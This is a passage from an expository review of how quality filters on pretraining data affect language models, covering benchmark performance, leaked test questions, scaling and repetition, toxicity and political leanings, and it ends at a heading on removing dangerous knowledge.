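The model trained on filtered text was better at research papers, mathematics and code, and worse at books, entertainment and informal conversation. Encyclopedic style alone doesn't explain the pattern, since the model was better on some Wikipedia articles and worse on others. The improvement on research papers is surprising, because Llama was prompted to concentrate on school-level material when rating the text. Apparently, school-level science prepares a model for research papers better than the average web page does.

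The tweet figures come from a nearly matched comparison, which the dialect studies lacked. Both models had the same design and amount of training, and the filter was the only difference between their datasets. Filtering roughly doubled perplexity on the white-aligned tweets and multiplied it by 2.3 on the African American English ones. This somewhat widened an already large gap, with perplexity on the African American English tweets going from 2.5 to 3.0 times that on the white-aligned tweets.

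Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, though, and a model can predict someone's spelling poorly but still understand their question and answer it correctly. Perplexity also falls when the test text appears in the training data, and the team deliberately left such overlaps in place to measure how well each dataset covered each source. Some of the advantage on Wikipedia's mathematics articles may therefore come from copies of those articles on other websites.

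### When stricter filtering hurts

A filter that helps a model at one setting can harm it at a stricter one. Leo Gao tested this in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, using a GPT-3-style classifier with OpenWebText2 as its trusted set. He varied the exponent in GPT-3's random draw from 1, which discards 41% of pages, to 8, which discards 93%. For each setting, he collected 40 gigabytes of surviving text and trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on it. Because the amount of text was fixed, any harm from stricter filtering couldn't be due to a smaller training set.

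As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tests rose and then fell. Some tests showed no clear trend, but most of the others followed the same curve, and the strictest filter almost never gave the highest accuracy. The turning point varied from test to test. Accuracy on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, dropped much more abruptly than on most other tests.

Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The classifier's score rises with quality, but also with superficial resemblance to pages that Reddit users share. As the filter gets stricter, it increasingly selects for that resemblance.

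This can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that a page's score is its usefulness plus its resemblance to the trusted set, and that the two are unrelated and follow equally wide bell curves. A page that scores 2 points above average will then be about 1 point above average in usefulness, and a page that scores 4 points above average will be about 2 points above. Usefulness rises only half as fast as the score, but stricter filtering still gives more useful pages. For accuracy to fall, the surviving pages must make a worse training set even though they are more useful individually, for instance because whole kinds of text are missing.

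A second experiment in the same paper gives some evidence for this. Gao trained another classifier to tell a collection of books from trusted web pages, and ran it on each filtered dataset. The share of book-like pages held steady until the filter discarded about 60% of the pool, then dropped sharply. Scores on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage from a novel, started to drop when the filter discarded roughly 80%. Pages that resembled medical abstracts disappeared earlier than the book-like ones, slightly before the main drop on PubMedQA.

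The order in which the two curves fall is consistent with one causing the other, but doesn't prove it. The second classifier also could assign only two labels, and much of the web resembles neither a novel nor a popular Reddit link. The falling share of "books" might therefore partly reflect the removal of junk that was mislabeled as books.

Li and colleagues' results support Gao's at a larger scale. Their OpenWebText2 filter kept 10% of pages, about as strict as Gao's stricter settings, and the data it kept scored below RefinedWeb. But keeping 10% worked best of the three cut-offs on the main tests when the trusted set was instructions and explanations. How strict a filter can be before it does damage must depend on what it selects for, so neither study's best setting is a safe guide for another filter.

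### Facts that few pages mention

Most questions in tests such as MMLU are about things that many pages explain, so losses of rare material should show up instead in questions about obscure people, places and events. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of a factual question and its answer. Models were more likely to answer correctly when there were more such documents. *CoLoTa* (2025), which introduces a test of common-sense reasoning about obscure subjects, describes the evidence for this link as causal as well as correlational.

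Larger models did better on rare facts, but Kandpal and colleagues estimated that the models of 2022 would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on the rarest. Models have since grown a great deal and their average performance has improved, but Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) conclude in their review of this research, *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that models still fail persistently on infrequent, specialised and cultural knowledge.

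A filter can make a model better or worse at recalling a rare fact. If a developer trains on the same number of tokens with or without the filter, how often the fact appears in training depends on two shares: the share k of pages mentioning the fact that the filter keeps, and the share K of the whole pool that it keeps. The fact will appear k/K times as often as it would without the filter. In the WebOrganizer data, FineWeb-Edu's filter favoured knowledge articles and removed most user reviews. A fact found only in knowledge articles would appear about four times as often after filtering, and one found only in user reviews about a tenth as often.

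Filtering may therefore make models more accurate about minor chemists and less accurate about discontinued sewing machines. This is an inference, because Kandpal and colleagues studied how often subjects appeared in training data, not the effects of quality filters. The comparison between categories also relies on averages, and a careful review of a sewing machine may be more likely to pass the filter than most reviews.

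The loss may not matter much for some uses. Kandpal and colleagues found that giving a model relevant documents with the question makes it less dependent on its training data. A model that can search the web could look up the sewing machine, provided that it searches when it needs to and the page is still online.

### What the tests leave out

Researchers choose their tests partly for convenience, and this can hide losses too. Penedo and colleagues wanted tests on which small models beat guessing, improve steadily during training and score similarly when trained on different random samples of the same data. These requirements make sense for comparing datasets with little compute, but they exclude tests of abilities that small models lack or that are hard to measure precisely. All eight tests they chose are multiple choice, so none requires a model to write a story or hold a conversation.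 They acknowledge that tests closer to how people use language models might be more reliable.

*Gaperon* tried to measure directly how well models write. Its filter had selected web text for accuracy, clarity and coherence, not for educational value. To test the finished models, it had various models continue 600 to 800 truncated documents from each of several collections, including short stories and abstracts of new research papers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct then graded the continuations and picked the best one.

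The judge rated the abstracts written by the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model above those written by OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1 models of about the same size. MMLU scores alone would not have predicted this, since Gaperon scored 52%, compared with 63% for OLMo 2 and 65% for Llama 3.1.

The filter may not explain the better result, since these models differ in almost everything about their training. The judge is also closely related to the model that rated pages for Gaperon's filter, so it may favour the kind of text that their model family rates highly. However, the small Llama model belongs to the same family and still did worse.

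### Better text, familiar questions or leaked answers?

Benchmarks can also overstate how good a filter is. A model's score may rise because the filtered text is better, but it may also rise because the text resembles the test in its subjects or its question-and-answer format. The text may even contain the actual test questions, which people often post online with their solutions. Only better text would help equally with tasks that look nothing like the test.

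The *Gaperon* team tested how filters rank leaked test questions. They took 35 questions from three tests: 15 from MMLU, 10 from GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and 10 from GPQA (difficult science questions). They put each question in its own document, along with its solution and any answer choices. They mixed these documents with 99,965 ordinary pages from FineWeb and had four classifiers rank all 100,000.

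DCLM's classifier put every MMLU and GSM8K item in the top 5%. FineWeb-Edu's also ranked them high, though less consistently. Gaperon's own classifier did not favour them much. In general, the classifiers that give the most benefit per training token also ranked the test items highest.

The likely reason is the text the classifiers learned from. DCLM's trusted set is full of short questions followed by direct answers, and FineWeb-Edu's rating prompt gives extra credit for exercises with solutions. If a leaked question ranks in the top 5% of a pool and the developer keeps only that 5%, the question becomes 20 times as common in the training data. DCLM keeps the top 10%, which would make it 10 times as common.

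The experiment used few items and presented them more neatly than most websites would. It shows that these filters would keep leaked questions, but not that such questions raise scores. Li and colleagues had already looked for that effect. They searched DCLM for pages containing an MMLU or HellaSwag question together with at least one of its answer options, deleted the matching text, and retrained a 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose slightly, from 51.8% to 52.7% on MMLU and from 77.9% to 78.4% on HellaSwag.

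The search for leaked test questions would have missed reworded ones. Its results are still the most direct evidence available, and they count against the idea that leaks are the main source of DCLM's gains.

The Gaperon team's other findings are harder to interpret. They searched OLMo 2's training data, which includes DCLM, for MMLU questions and found exact matches for 24% of them, compared with 1% for the first OLMo. The two models drew on different collections of text, and a filter can't add pages to a collection, so the difference may not come from filtering. Some of the matches were also generic phrases such as "Which of the following statements is true?"

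OLMo 2 scored 6.2 points higher on the matched questions than on the rest. Eight other models, not counting one that the team had trained on the test itself, scored between 3.8 and 8.4 points higher on the same questions, so OLMo 2's gap doesn't by itself show memorisation. The models may all have been trained on leaked copies, or the matched questions may just be easier.

That one exception shows that it can take a lot of leaked test material to change a score late in training. The team continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture that deliberately included test questions and answers. This test material had to make up about 16% of the mixture before the model's average score matched that of Qwen2-7B, a stronger model of similar size. Accidental leaks would be far rarer, but the team cites research in which models memorised test items much more completely when the items appeared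 early in training.

The contaminated model also improved on CareQA, a set of medical exam questions that the team had left out of the mixture. Its accuracy rose from 39% to as much as 56%. The model can't have memorised those answers from the added test data, so it probably got better at answering exam questions of that kind or learned related facts from the other tests.

This suggests that resemblance matters more than leaks, and other comparisons support this. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2025) compared several classifiers by training 1-billion-parameter models and averaging their scores on nine tests. A method that ranks pages by their similarity to benchmark questions did best, at 53.8%. A classifier using DCLM's trusted set gave 51.4%, and one based on Llama's ratings gave 51.3%.

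The scoring method can also change which filter seems better. On MMLU, one program checks which answer letter a model gives the highest probability, while another compares the probabilities of the full written answers. Li and colleagues found that models trained on DCLM and FineWeb-Edu scored about the same on full answers, but the DCLM model scored nearly 10 points higher on letters. DCLM's text may make a model better at handling lettered choices without teaching it many more facts. Or full-answer scoring may not be sensitive enough to show a real difference, since it also gave nearly equal scores to several stronger models whose letter scores clearly differed.

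Li and colleagues also tried replacing a third of the training text with Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and answers from a technical forum. This raised the main average for C4 by 2.2 points but lowered it for DCLM by 1.2. It seems more likely that web pages chosen by a simple classifier are closer to what the 22 tests measure than that they are better in every way than books and encyclopedias, especially since the tests leave out much of what code and research papers teach.

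Still, resemblance to test questions probably doesn't explain all of the gain from filtering. In a small trial, *Gaperon* trained four models with 1.5 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens each. The best two, one trained on FineWeb-Edu and the other on the top 10% of pages according to Gaperon's classifier, both beat a model trained on unfiltered text. Gaperon's classifier had not strongly favored test questions, so its gain is harder to attribute to leaks or an exam-like format. However, the trial averaged scores from five tests that did not include MMLU, and the full-sized Gaperon models later fell furthest behind their competitors on MMLU and HellaSwag.

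## Does filtering still help when computing power is plentiful?

Most of the training experiments so far used so little text that the filtered pages could supply it without much repetition. Developers of large models sometimes need more text than passes the filter. DCLM's filtered corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens, while a typical production model trains on more than 15 trillion, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*. A developer with enough computing power to train on that many tokens must either repeat the pages that passed the filter or include some that failed.

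Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, showed with CLIP-style image models that whether filtering helps depends on how much computing power is used for training. They compared training on 128 million captioned pictures with training on only the tenth that had the best CLIP scores. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered set had a much higher average score across 18 tests. Beyond about 450 million, the model trained on the full set scored higher. By then the model trained on filtered data had seen each picture about 35 times.

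This happens because repeated examples lose value. Goyal and colleagues assume that an example's usefulness halves after a fixed number of repeats. Suppose it halves every 5 repeats, and a well-captioned picture starts out four times as useful as an ordinary one. After 10 repeats, it is only as useful as an ordinary picture the model hasn't seen.

### Repeating the best pages

Language models can tolerate a fair amount of repeated data if developers adjust the training. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 12.6 billion parameters on DCLM's selection, roughly the top tenth of the rule-filtered RefinedWeb. The largest model averaged 0.550 on DCLM's 22 main tests after one pass over fresh text, and 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much text. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero and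 so discourages memorising, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523.

With this adjustment, ten passes over DCLM's selection beat one pass over all of RefinedWeb at every budget tested. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) reports a similar result for German, using models with up to 1 billion parameters. For developers with budgets like these, filtering strictly and training repeatedly on what remains is a sound choice.

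But Fang and colleagues compared training repeatedly on a small collection with training once on a large one, RefinedWeb. They acknowledge that the result could reverse if text were much scarcer than computing power, because the developer could then repeat RefinedWeb too.

### Training on everything

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied that situation. The title alludes to an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, and the authors suggest that filters designed by people may eventually lose to simply using all the data. They ask how low a model's loss can go on a given collection of text D if computing power is free:

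`best loss(D) = minimum over M and N of loss(D, M, N)`

Here M is the number of parameters and N is the number of training steps. Nobody can compute this for all of Common Crawl, so Mohri and colleagues took random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from DCLM's raw 240-trillion-token pool. They applied five filters to the smallest sample. Their models had between 15 million and 7 billion parameters, and they trained many of them repeatedly on the same text, tuning the weight decay.

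| Filter | Share of tokens kept | Tokens left | Passes for each pass over the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 670 million | 1 |
| Common English words | 50.4% | 338 million | 2 |
| Repetition within a page | 45.3% | 304 million | 2.2 |
| English detector | 28.2% | 189 million | 3.5 |
| RefinedWeb | 13% | 87 million | 8 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 2.1% | 14 million | 48 |

The last column shows how many times a model must train on each filtered set to see as many tokens as the pool contains. Only DCLM-Baseline includes a learned quality filter. The English detector is also a trained model, but it classifies text by language, not quality.

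As computing power increased, the unfiltered pool went from the worst choice of training data to the best. But even after 100 billion tokens of training, the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse when trained on the pool than on any of the four looser filtered sets, with no sign that it would catch up. In models with 330 million parameters or more, the pool eventually gave a lower loss than all five filtered sets, and this happened sooner in larger models.

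Because 14 million tokens may be far too little text for a fair test of DCLM's filter, Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, more than RefinedWeb's share. The pool and the more loosely filtered sets still gave better results, given a large enough model and enough training. Scores on three question-answering tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

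### Adding junk on purpose

If unfiltered text does little harm, adding junk should do little harm too. Mohri and colleagues tested this with two kinds of junk. They invented 10,000 "words" by stringing together random letters and filled documents with them. They also took web pages from outside the pool and shuffled the words on each page.

Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. The damage from random strings shrank as models grew, and adding a small amount helped slightly. Shuffled pages were more useful. After about 11 billion tokens of training, 330-million-parameter models did better with shuffled pages than without them, except when there were eight times as many shuffled tokens as ordinary ones. A shuffled page about France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so a model can learn that the words are related.

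The added text did have a drawback, though it matters little for most uses. The advantage disappeared when the model had to predict the first word of a document, with no earlier text to show whether the document was shuffled.

If pages with scrambled sentences can lower the loss, much of the pool's advantage may come from simple facts about which words occur together, or from more varied text that makes the model memorise less. The filters need not have wrongly rejected valuable pages for the pool to do better. Its better result shows that the rejected text was useful as a whole, but not that the useful part was hard, rare or written by minorities.

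### Why a larger model might cope

Mohri and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why size matters. It predicts outputs from inputs by multiplying by a matrix, and the matrix's rank limits how many separate patterns the model can store. Each kind of text has one pattern, and the inputs for different kinds don't overlap, so the model can always tell them apart. With rank r, the lowest possible error is:

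`error = unavoidable noise + sum of σ² for all patterns after the r strongest`

The strength σ of a pattern depends partly on how common it is. Suppose a pool is 60% spam, 35% ordinary prose and 5% loom repair guides, and the three patterns are unrelated and otherwise equally strong. A model with room for only two patterns does best by learning spam and prose, so it never learns about looms. If a filter removes the spam, the same model has room for the repair guides.

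In this example, spam crowds the rare repair guides out of a small model. A model with room for three patterns can learn everything, so removing the spam doesn't help it. A filter that also removes the repair guides only harms this larger model, because it can no longer learn them.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it can't explain the effects of repetition. Real web pages of different kinds also overlap, and a model can't always distinguish them. The theorem is better as an illustration of how the experimental results could arise than as evidence that they will hold for much larger models.

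### How much computing power is enough?

The training needed for the pool to overtake RefinedWeb grows faster than the pool. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion, and ten passes over 10 billion. For a given model, computation is roughly proportional to the number of tokens processed, so making the pool 15 times as large multiplied the computation by about 150. Models with 80 million parameters trained on the largest pool never overtook those trained on RefinedWeb, but larger models needed fewer passes.

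Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the full 240 trillion tokens, once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes over the pool. Both times, they estimated the crossover at near 10³⁰ operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs (5 × 10²⁶) and ten times a forecast they cite for 2030.

The agreement between the two methods is less reassuring than it looks. At 10³⁰ operations, the first implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters trained on about 40 passes through the pool, and the second implies about 170 trillion parameters and 4 passes. Both curves fit the measurements closely, but the largest pool measured was 24,000 times smaller than the one in the projection. The projection also covers only RefinedWeb, whose quality rules are hand-written. The computing power needed to overtake a learned filter such as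 DCLM's at full scale is unknown.

Colin Raffel (2026), one of C4's creators, writes in *Updates, April 2026* that he would have told "the opposite story" from the same projection. He calculates that 10³⁰ operations would take a few hundred years on 100,000 Nvidia B200 chips. Companies such as Google have larger crawls than Common Crawl, and developers can add machine-written text, both of which would push the crossover further away. Raffel concludes that filtering is clearly important at any realistic budget, especially for small models.

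Raffel's argument seems right for general-purpose English models, and Mohri and colleagues themselves expect filtering to remain important wherever computing power is limited. The argument is weaker for small pools. In the experiments, a pool of 10 billion tokens reached the crossover at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, a modest training run today. A developer working with one of the web's smaller languages or a narrow specialist field could reach it long before anyone training on the whole web. This is an inference, since the study didn't sample such pools separately.

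### Duplicates, repetition and model design

A small random sample of the web contains few copies of the same page, but the full crawl contains many. Fang and colleagues found that near-duplicates made up 33% of one version of DCLM's filtered data and 83% of a version built from 20 times as much of the crawl. Training on the full pool could therefore repeat text far more often than the number of passes suggests.

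Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, trained more than 2,000 models on 23 versions of Common Crawl text. Removing exact copies cut the data by only 17%, but their fitted curves suggest it reduced the computation needed about 100-fold. The versions that looked best at small scales were often not the best at larger ones, which is a reason to distrust long extrapolations.

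A developer could remove copies without removing pages with low quality scores, though. But *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which studies the damage from repeated text in models with up to 344 million parameters, warns against discarding useful text from minority domains or small languages just because it looks repetitive.

Mohri and colleagues' training method may have put the filtered sets at a disadvantage. These sets needed the most repetition, so they had the most to gain from strong weight decay, which limits memorising. The researchers tested weight decay values from 0.1 to 0.5. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that a value of 1.0 reduced overfitting by about 70%. The two set-ups may not be directly comparable, but stronger weight decay could well delay the point at which the unfiltered pool outperforms the filtered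 sets.

Mohri and colleagues also tested only dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which processes each token with only a few of the model's many parts. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found that repeating training data harms these models sooner. In the smallest models they tested, the damage became noticeable at four passes through the data, compared with eight for dense models. After 32 passes, mixture-of-experts models had lost their usual advantage over dense ones.

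That counts against strict filters, which force a developer to repeat text sooner. But it may also make the many passes over the pool in Mohri and colleagues' projection less practical, so the effect on the crossover is unclear. Their study also left out post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and behave in certain ways. A small difference in loss might disappear at that stage, or junk absorbed earlier might matter more.

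### False text that looks true

A model can easily recognise random letters as junk. A well-written page that gives Copenhagen as the capital of France is more dangerous, because nothing in its style shows that it is wrong. Mohri and colleagues expect that a model of any size will learn the wrong answer if it is trained on enough such pages.

In an appendix, they derive when a filter would help. They treat the model as taking a vote among similar training examples. If p is the share of votes for the correct answer, c is the share of correct votes that survive the filter, and w is the share of wrong votes that survive, the reduction in error is:

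`gain = −log(p + (1 − p) × w/c)`

If 90% of the votes are correct, a filter that keeps 10% of the correct votes and 1% of the wrong ones raises the correct share to about 99%. A filter that keeps 5% of the correct votes and 10% of the wrong ones lowers it to about 82%. This could happen if the correct information were mostly in rambling forum posts and the false version were in polished articles. The replica of GPT-3's filter gave a high score to a false news story.

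The formula depends only on proportions, so a filter that removed 99% of both correct and wrong votes would not change the result. In practice, removing 99% of the pages on a rare subject might leave nothing to learn from.

To see how common false pages are, Mohri and colleagues searched Common Crawl for documents related to MMLU questions and had GPT-5 mini classify them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. For world religions, 5.89 supported it and none contradicted it. Few people have a reason to spread false answers to astronomy exams, so false pages may be more common on topics the search didn't cover, such as vaccines, elections or ethnic minorities.

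### Lower loss on whose text?

The study's main measure was the average loss on the three collections C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia. The first two are filtered and a language model wrote the third, so all three should favour models trained on filtered text. Training on the unfiltered pool still gave a lower loss, which makes the main result more impressive.

This is also surprising because much of the pool isn't English. The English detector rejected 72% of the tokens, and all three test collections are in English, yet large models did better with the rejected text than without it.

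The measure is almost useless for judging performance on minority text. C4 and FineWeb-Edu contain so little African American English that a model could become much better or worse at predicting it without visibly changing the average. In Penedo and colleagues' experiment, filtering more than doubled perplexity on African American English tweets, so training on the unfiltered pool would probably help. But that experiment used ordinary amounts of computing power, and nobody has yet reported an equivalent for large models trained on the pool for many passes.

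### Between strict filtering and none

Jha and colleagues come closest to an independent check of the Bitter Lesson study, since they also used DCLM's raw pool and its filtered version. Filtered text was better when there was enough of both to train without repetition. But one pass over unfiltered text beat 32 passes over the strictly filtered version. They think an intermediate level of filtering would probably beat both. Their models had only 80 million active parameters, so the comparison supports the argument about scarcity more than the one about model size.

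Sedova, Seto and colleagues tested intermediate filters in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026). They ranked pages with DCLM's classifier and mixed the best ones with ordinary web text, which never ran out. The top 1% came to 26 million tokens. After 30 billion tokens of training, the lowest loss was 2.80 with the top 1% and 2.33 with a broader selection from the top 10%. Early in training, a selection from the top 5% had done better than the one from the top 10%.

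The researchers measured loss on the examples used to train DCLM's classifier, so the model trained on the broader selection was better even at predicting the kind of text the strict filter was designed to select. Mixing in ordinary text also made repetition safer. In their experiments with other scarce text, such as German, repeating it 15 to 20 times often worked best, because the ordinary text kept supplying new material.

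Loosening the filter may pay off even before repetition becomes a problem. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that the best keep fraction rose from 3% at 10²⁰ operations to a projected 30% at 10²³, with no page repeated. Its fitted formula is:

`best percentage to keep = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × (operations)^0.25`

Taken literally, the formula implies that keeping 100% of the pool becomes best at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is less than the largest training runs already use. That looks like a much earlier crossover than 10³⁰, but the pool had already been lightly filtered, so keeping all of it doesn't mean training on raw web pages. The formula is based on models trained with at most 10²² operations, and the paper warns that a different curve might fit better as the percentage approaches 100. When model size stayed fixed and only the training grew longer, the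 best filter loosened much more slowly.

Another option is to keep the lower-rated pages but label them. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that models trained on labeled text of mixed quality did better than models trained only on the higher-rated text. Training on only the top tier started to hurt performance beyond 10²¹ operations.

According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection's engineers still discard low-ranked pages, but they repeat the best tiers of web text most often. The ranking still matters, because with the same repeat schedule, Reflection's own classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's on general web text.

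## Can filtering change a model's values?

Loss and benchmark scores show little about how a model responds when someone asks about immigration, insults a minority or wants help with something dangerous. Here, a model's "values" are the judgements, refusals, stereotypes, and political or cultural positions in its responses when researchers test it, whether or not it believes anything.

Some chatbots run a separate model, called a guardrail, that blocks messages it classifies as unsafe. If a chatbot refuses to discuss transgender people, its guardrail may be responsible rather than its training data. Stranisci and colleagues ran three guardrails on sentences that pretraining filters had already flagged. One of them, Qwen3Guard, marked 68% of the sentences mentioning transgender people as unsafe, compared with 44% of those mentioning people who aren't transgender.

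To find out whether a quality filter changes a model's values, researchers would have to train two models that differ only in the filter, give both the same later training, and ask them the same questions. Nobody seems to have published such a test for political, moral or cultural positions. One controlled experiment measured toxic output (insulting, obscene or threatening text), and the other evidence is indirect.

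### Quality filters and toxic output

Longpre and colleagues trained models on filtered and unfiltered versions of C4. They gave each model prompts likely to draw out toxic text, including some about gender, race and religion, and scored the continuations with Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier. They also trained each model further to recognise toxic text and tested it on four sets of examples. The table shows the average change relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4.

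| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, light | 91% | +7.3% | −0.1% |
| Quality, strict | 46% | +9.6% | +1.8% |
| Quality, reversed (highest scorers removed) | 73% | +9.7% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity, light | 95% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Toxicity, strict | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Toxicity, reversed (least toxic removed) | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| C4's word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% |

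Removing low-quality text made the models' output more toxic. This may be because polished writing can still be toxic. Books contained the most toxic text of any source in the Pile, yet the quality classifier rated them highly. When Longpre and colleagues trained a model on the Pile without its books, toxic output fell by about 6%. When they left out Wikipedia instead, it rose by about 4%. A filter could therefore change how toxic a model is by changing the mix of sources, even if it doesn't detect toxicity.

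But removing the highest-quality text also raised toxic output, which this explanation doesn't predict. The effect may also be smaller than it looks. Most of the rise comes from the prompts about gender, race and religion, where the toxicity figure went from 3.4 to between 3.8 and 4.3, with margins of error of 0.6 to 0.8. Longpre and colleagues report a second set of results for unfiltered C4, where that figure is 3.9. Compared with those results, the quality filters raised toxic output by only about 3% to 6%. So this is weak evidence that quality filtering makes models more toxic, though it counts against assuming that cleaner text makes a better-behaved model.

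### Removing toxic text on purpose

The toxicity filters had much larger effects. The strictest one halved toxic output, but it also made the models worse at recognising toxicity, even after further training on that task. Accuracy fell by only one or two points on two of the test sets, but from 84.2% to 75.6% on the hardest one, which consisted of examples people had written to fool a classifier. A model that has seen little abuse may still recognise slurs but miss veiled insults.

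Longpre and colleagues recommend the reversed filter for models that will be used as moderators, because the model trained with it did best on all four recognition tests, although it also produced the most toxic output.

The halving of toxic output is a weak measurement because the experiment used Perspective both to filter the training text and to score the results. If Perspective wrongly rates some harmless kind of writing as toxic, a model that never learned to write that way will score as less toxic. This is a realistic worry for minority text. In 2021, studies by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues reported that detoxified models became worse at modelling such text. Those models are now much older, but harm filters still remove text about some groups more often than text about others.

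### When toxic text makes correction easier

Few people use a model straight after pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Post-training usually follows, so what matters is how toxic the model is after that. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether including some toxic text in pretraining could make it easier to reduce the model's toxicity later. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on about 20 billion tokens of C4, then made further versions by adding text from 4chan, an online forum known for its abusive posts. The 4chan text made up 5% to 25% of the training data in these versions.

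They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The simplest was a prompt asking for respectful answers. They also tried steering, which means finding a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to toxicity and pushing the activity the other way as the model writes. The other methods were supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on good example answers, and direct preference optimisation, which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts about 13 demographic groups.

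| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 38.9 | 27.5 |

The model trained on 4chan started out more toxic than the C4-only model but ended up less toxic under every correction. The comparison under strong steering unfairly favors the 4chan model, because the steering damaged its general ability to predict text much more than the C4-only model's (a loss of 3.23 against 2.88). Weak steering gives a fairer comparison, since the two losses were almost equal, and the 4chan model was still less than half as toxic as the C4-only model. With supervised fine-tuning, a very common method, its advantage was under two points.

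The proposed explanation is geometric. A model represents a concept as a direction in a space with many dimensions, but it has more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The paper defines the entanglement of concept i as its largest overlap with any other concept:

`entanglement(i) = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|`

Here each v is a direction of length 1, so an overlap of 0 means none and 1 means two concepts lie on the same line. With N concepts in M dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by at least √((N − M)/((N − 1)M)), which is about 0.43 in a toy model with 12 patterns and 4 dimensions. Patterns that were made rare in the toy model's training data became more entangled than the rest, and adding examples reduced the overlap. If toxicity is rare in the training data, pushing against it may therefore disturb unrelated concepts that point in a similar direction.

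Simple classifiers could detect toxicity from the larger models' internal activity more accurately when those models had been trained on 4chan. This fits the explanation, though the improvement was only about one percentage point on average.

The experiment has limits as evidence about filters. The researchers added 4chan text to a clean corpus without removing any of the clean text, so the models trained on 4chan also saw more text overall. 4chan is an extreme source, and toxicity after steering rose again when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data. A developer who stops filtering a whole crawl would get a different mixture, and 10% might be far too much for a larger model. Still, the results are a good reason to judge a toxicity filter by the finished model, since testing the models before steering would have led to the opposite conclusion.

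### Political positions

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared the political content of training data with the positions of three families of models. They used language models to label hundreds of thousands of sampled documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and to record whether each political document supported or opposed eight policies, such as stricter limits on migration. A corpus's stance on a policy is:

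`stance = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)`

To measure the models' stances, the researchers collected 239 statements from websites that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They put each statement to each model in 72 versions, 30 times per version, because models often change their answers when the wording changes.

Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every corpus, and the models mostly favoured left-leaning policies. Across the eight policies, the correlation between a model's stances and those of its training data averaged 0.88. This correlation alone doesn't show that models pick up their political stances from their own training data, because the four pretraining corpora were also very similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96. If a model correlates at 0.88 with one corpus, and that corpus correlates at 0.96 with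 a second, the model must correlate with the second at 0.71 or more. A model could therefore match a corpus it had never seen nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues describe the link as associative, not causal.

The similarity of the corpora is more informative about filtering, because their developers curated them differently. The Pile and RefinedWeb, which Ceron and colleagues call the least curated, had 2.55 and 2.27 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. Dolma 3, used for most of Olmo 3's pretraining, had 1.77, and Dolmino 3, a more heavily filtered corpus used at a later stage, had 1.66. On each policy, all four leaned in the same direction, but how strongly they leaned varied, most clearly on foreign and economic policy.

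Curation may thus change how one-sided a corpus is without reversing which side it favors. But the corpora draw on different sources, so the differences between them can't be attributed to filters. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true left-to-right ratios may be higher.

Post-training could easily affect a model's politics more than filtering does. The two sets of post-training data for Olmo 3 contained proportionally less political text, but left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.3 to 1 in one set and 4.5 to 1 in the other. Olmo 3 already leaned in the same directions before post-training, and its stances were mostly stronger afterwards. If a quality filter shifted a model's politics slightly, post-training on such data might hide or outweigh the shift.

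### Removing dangerous knowledge

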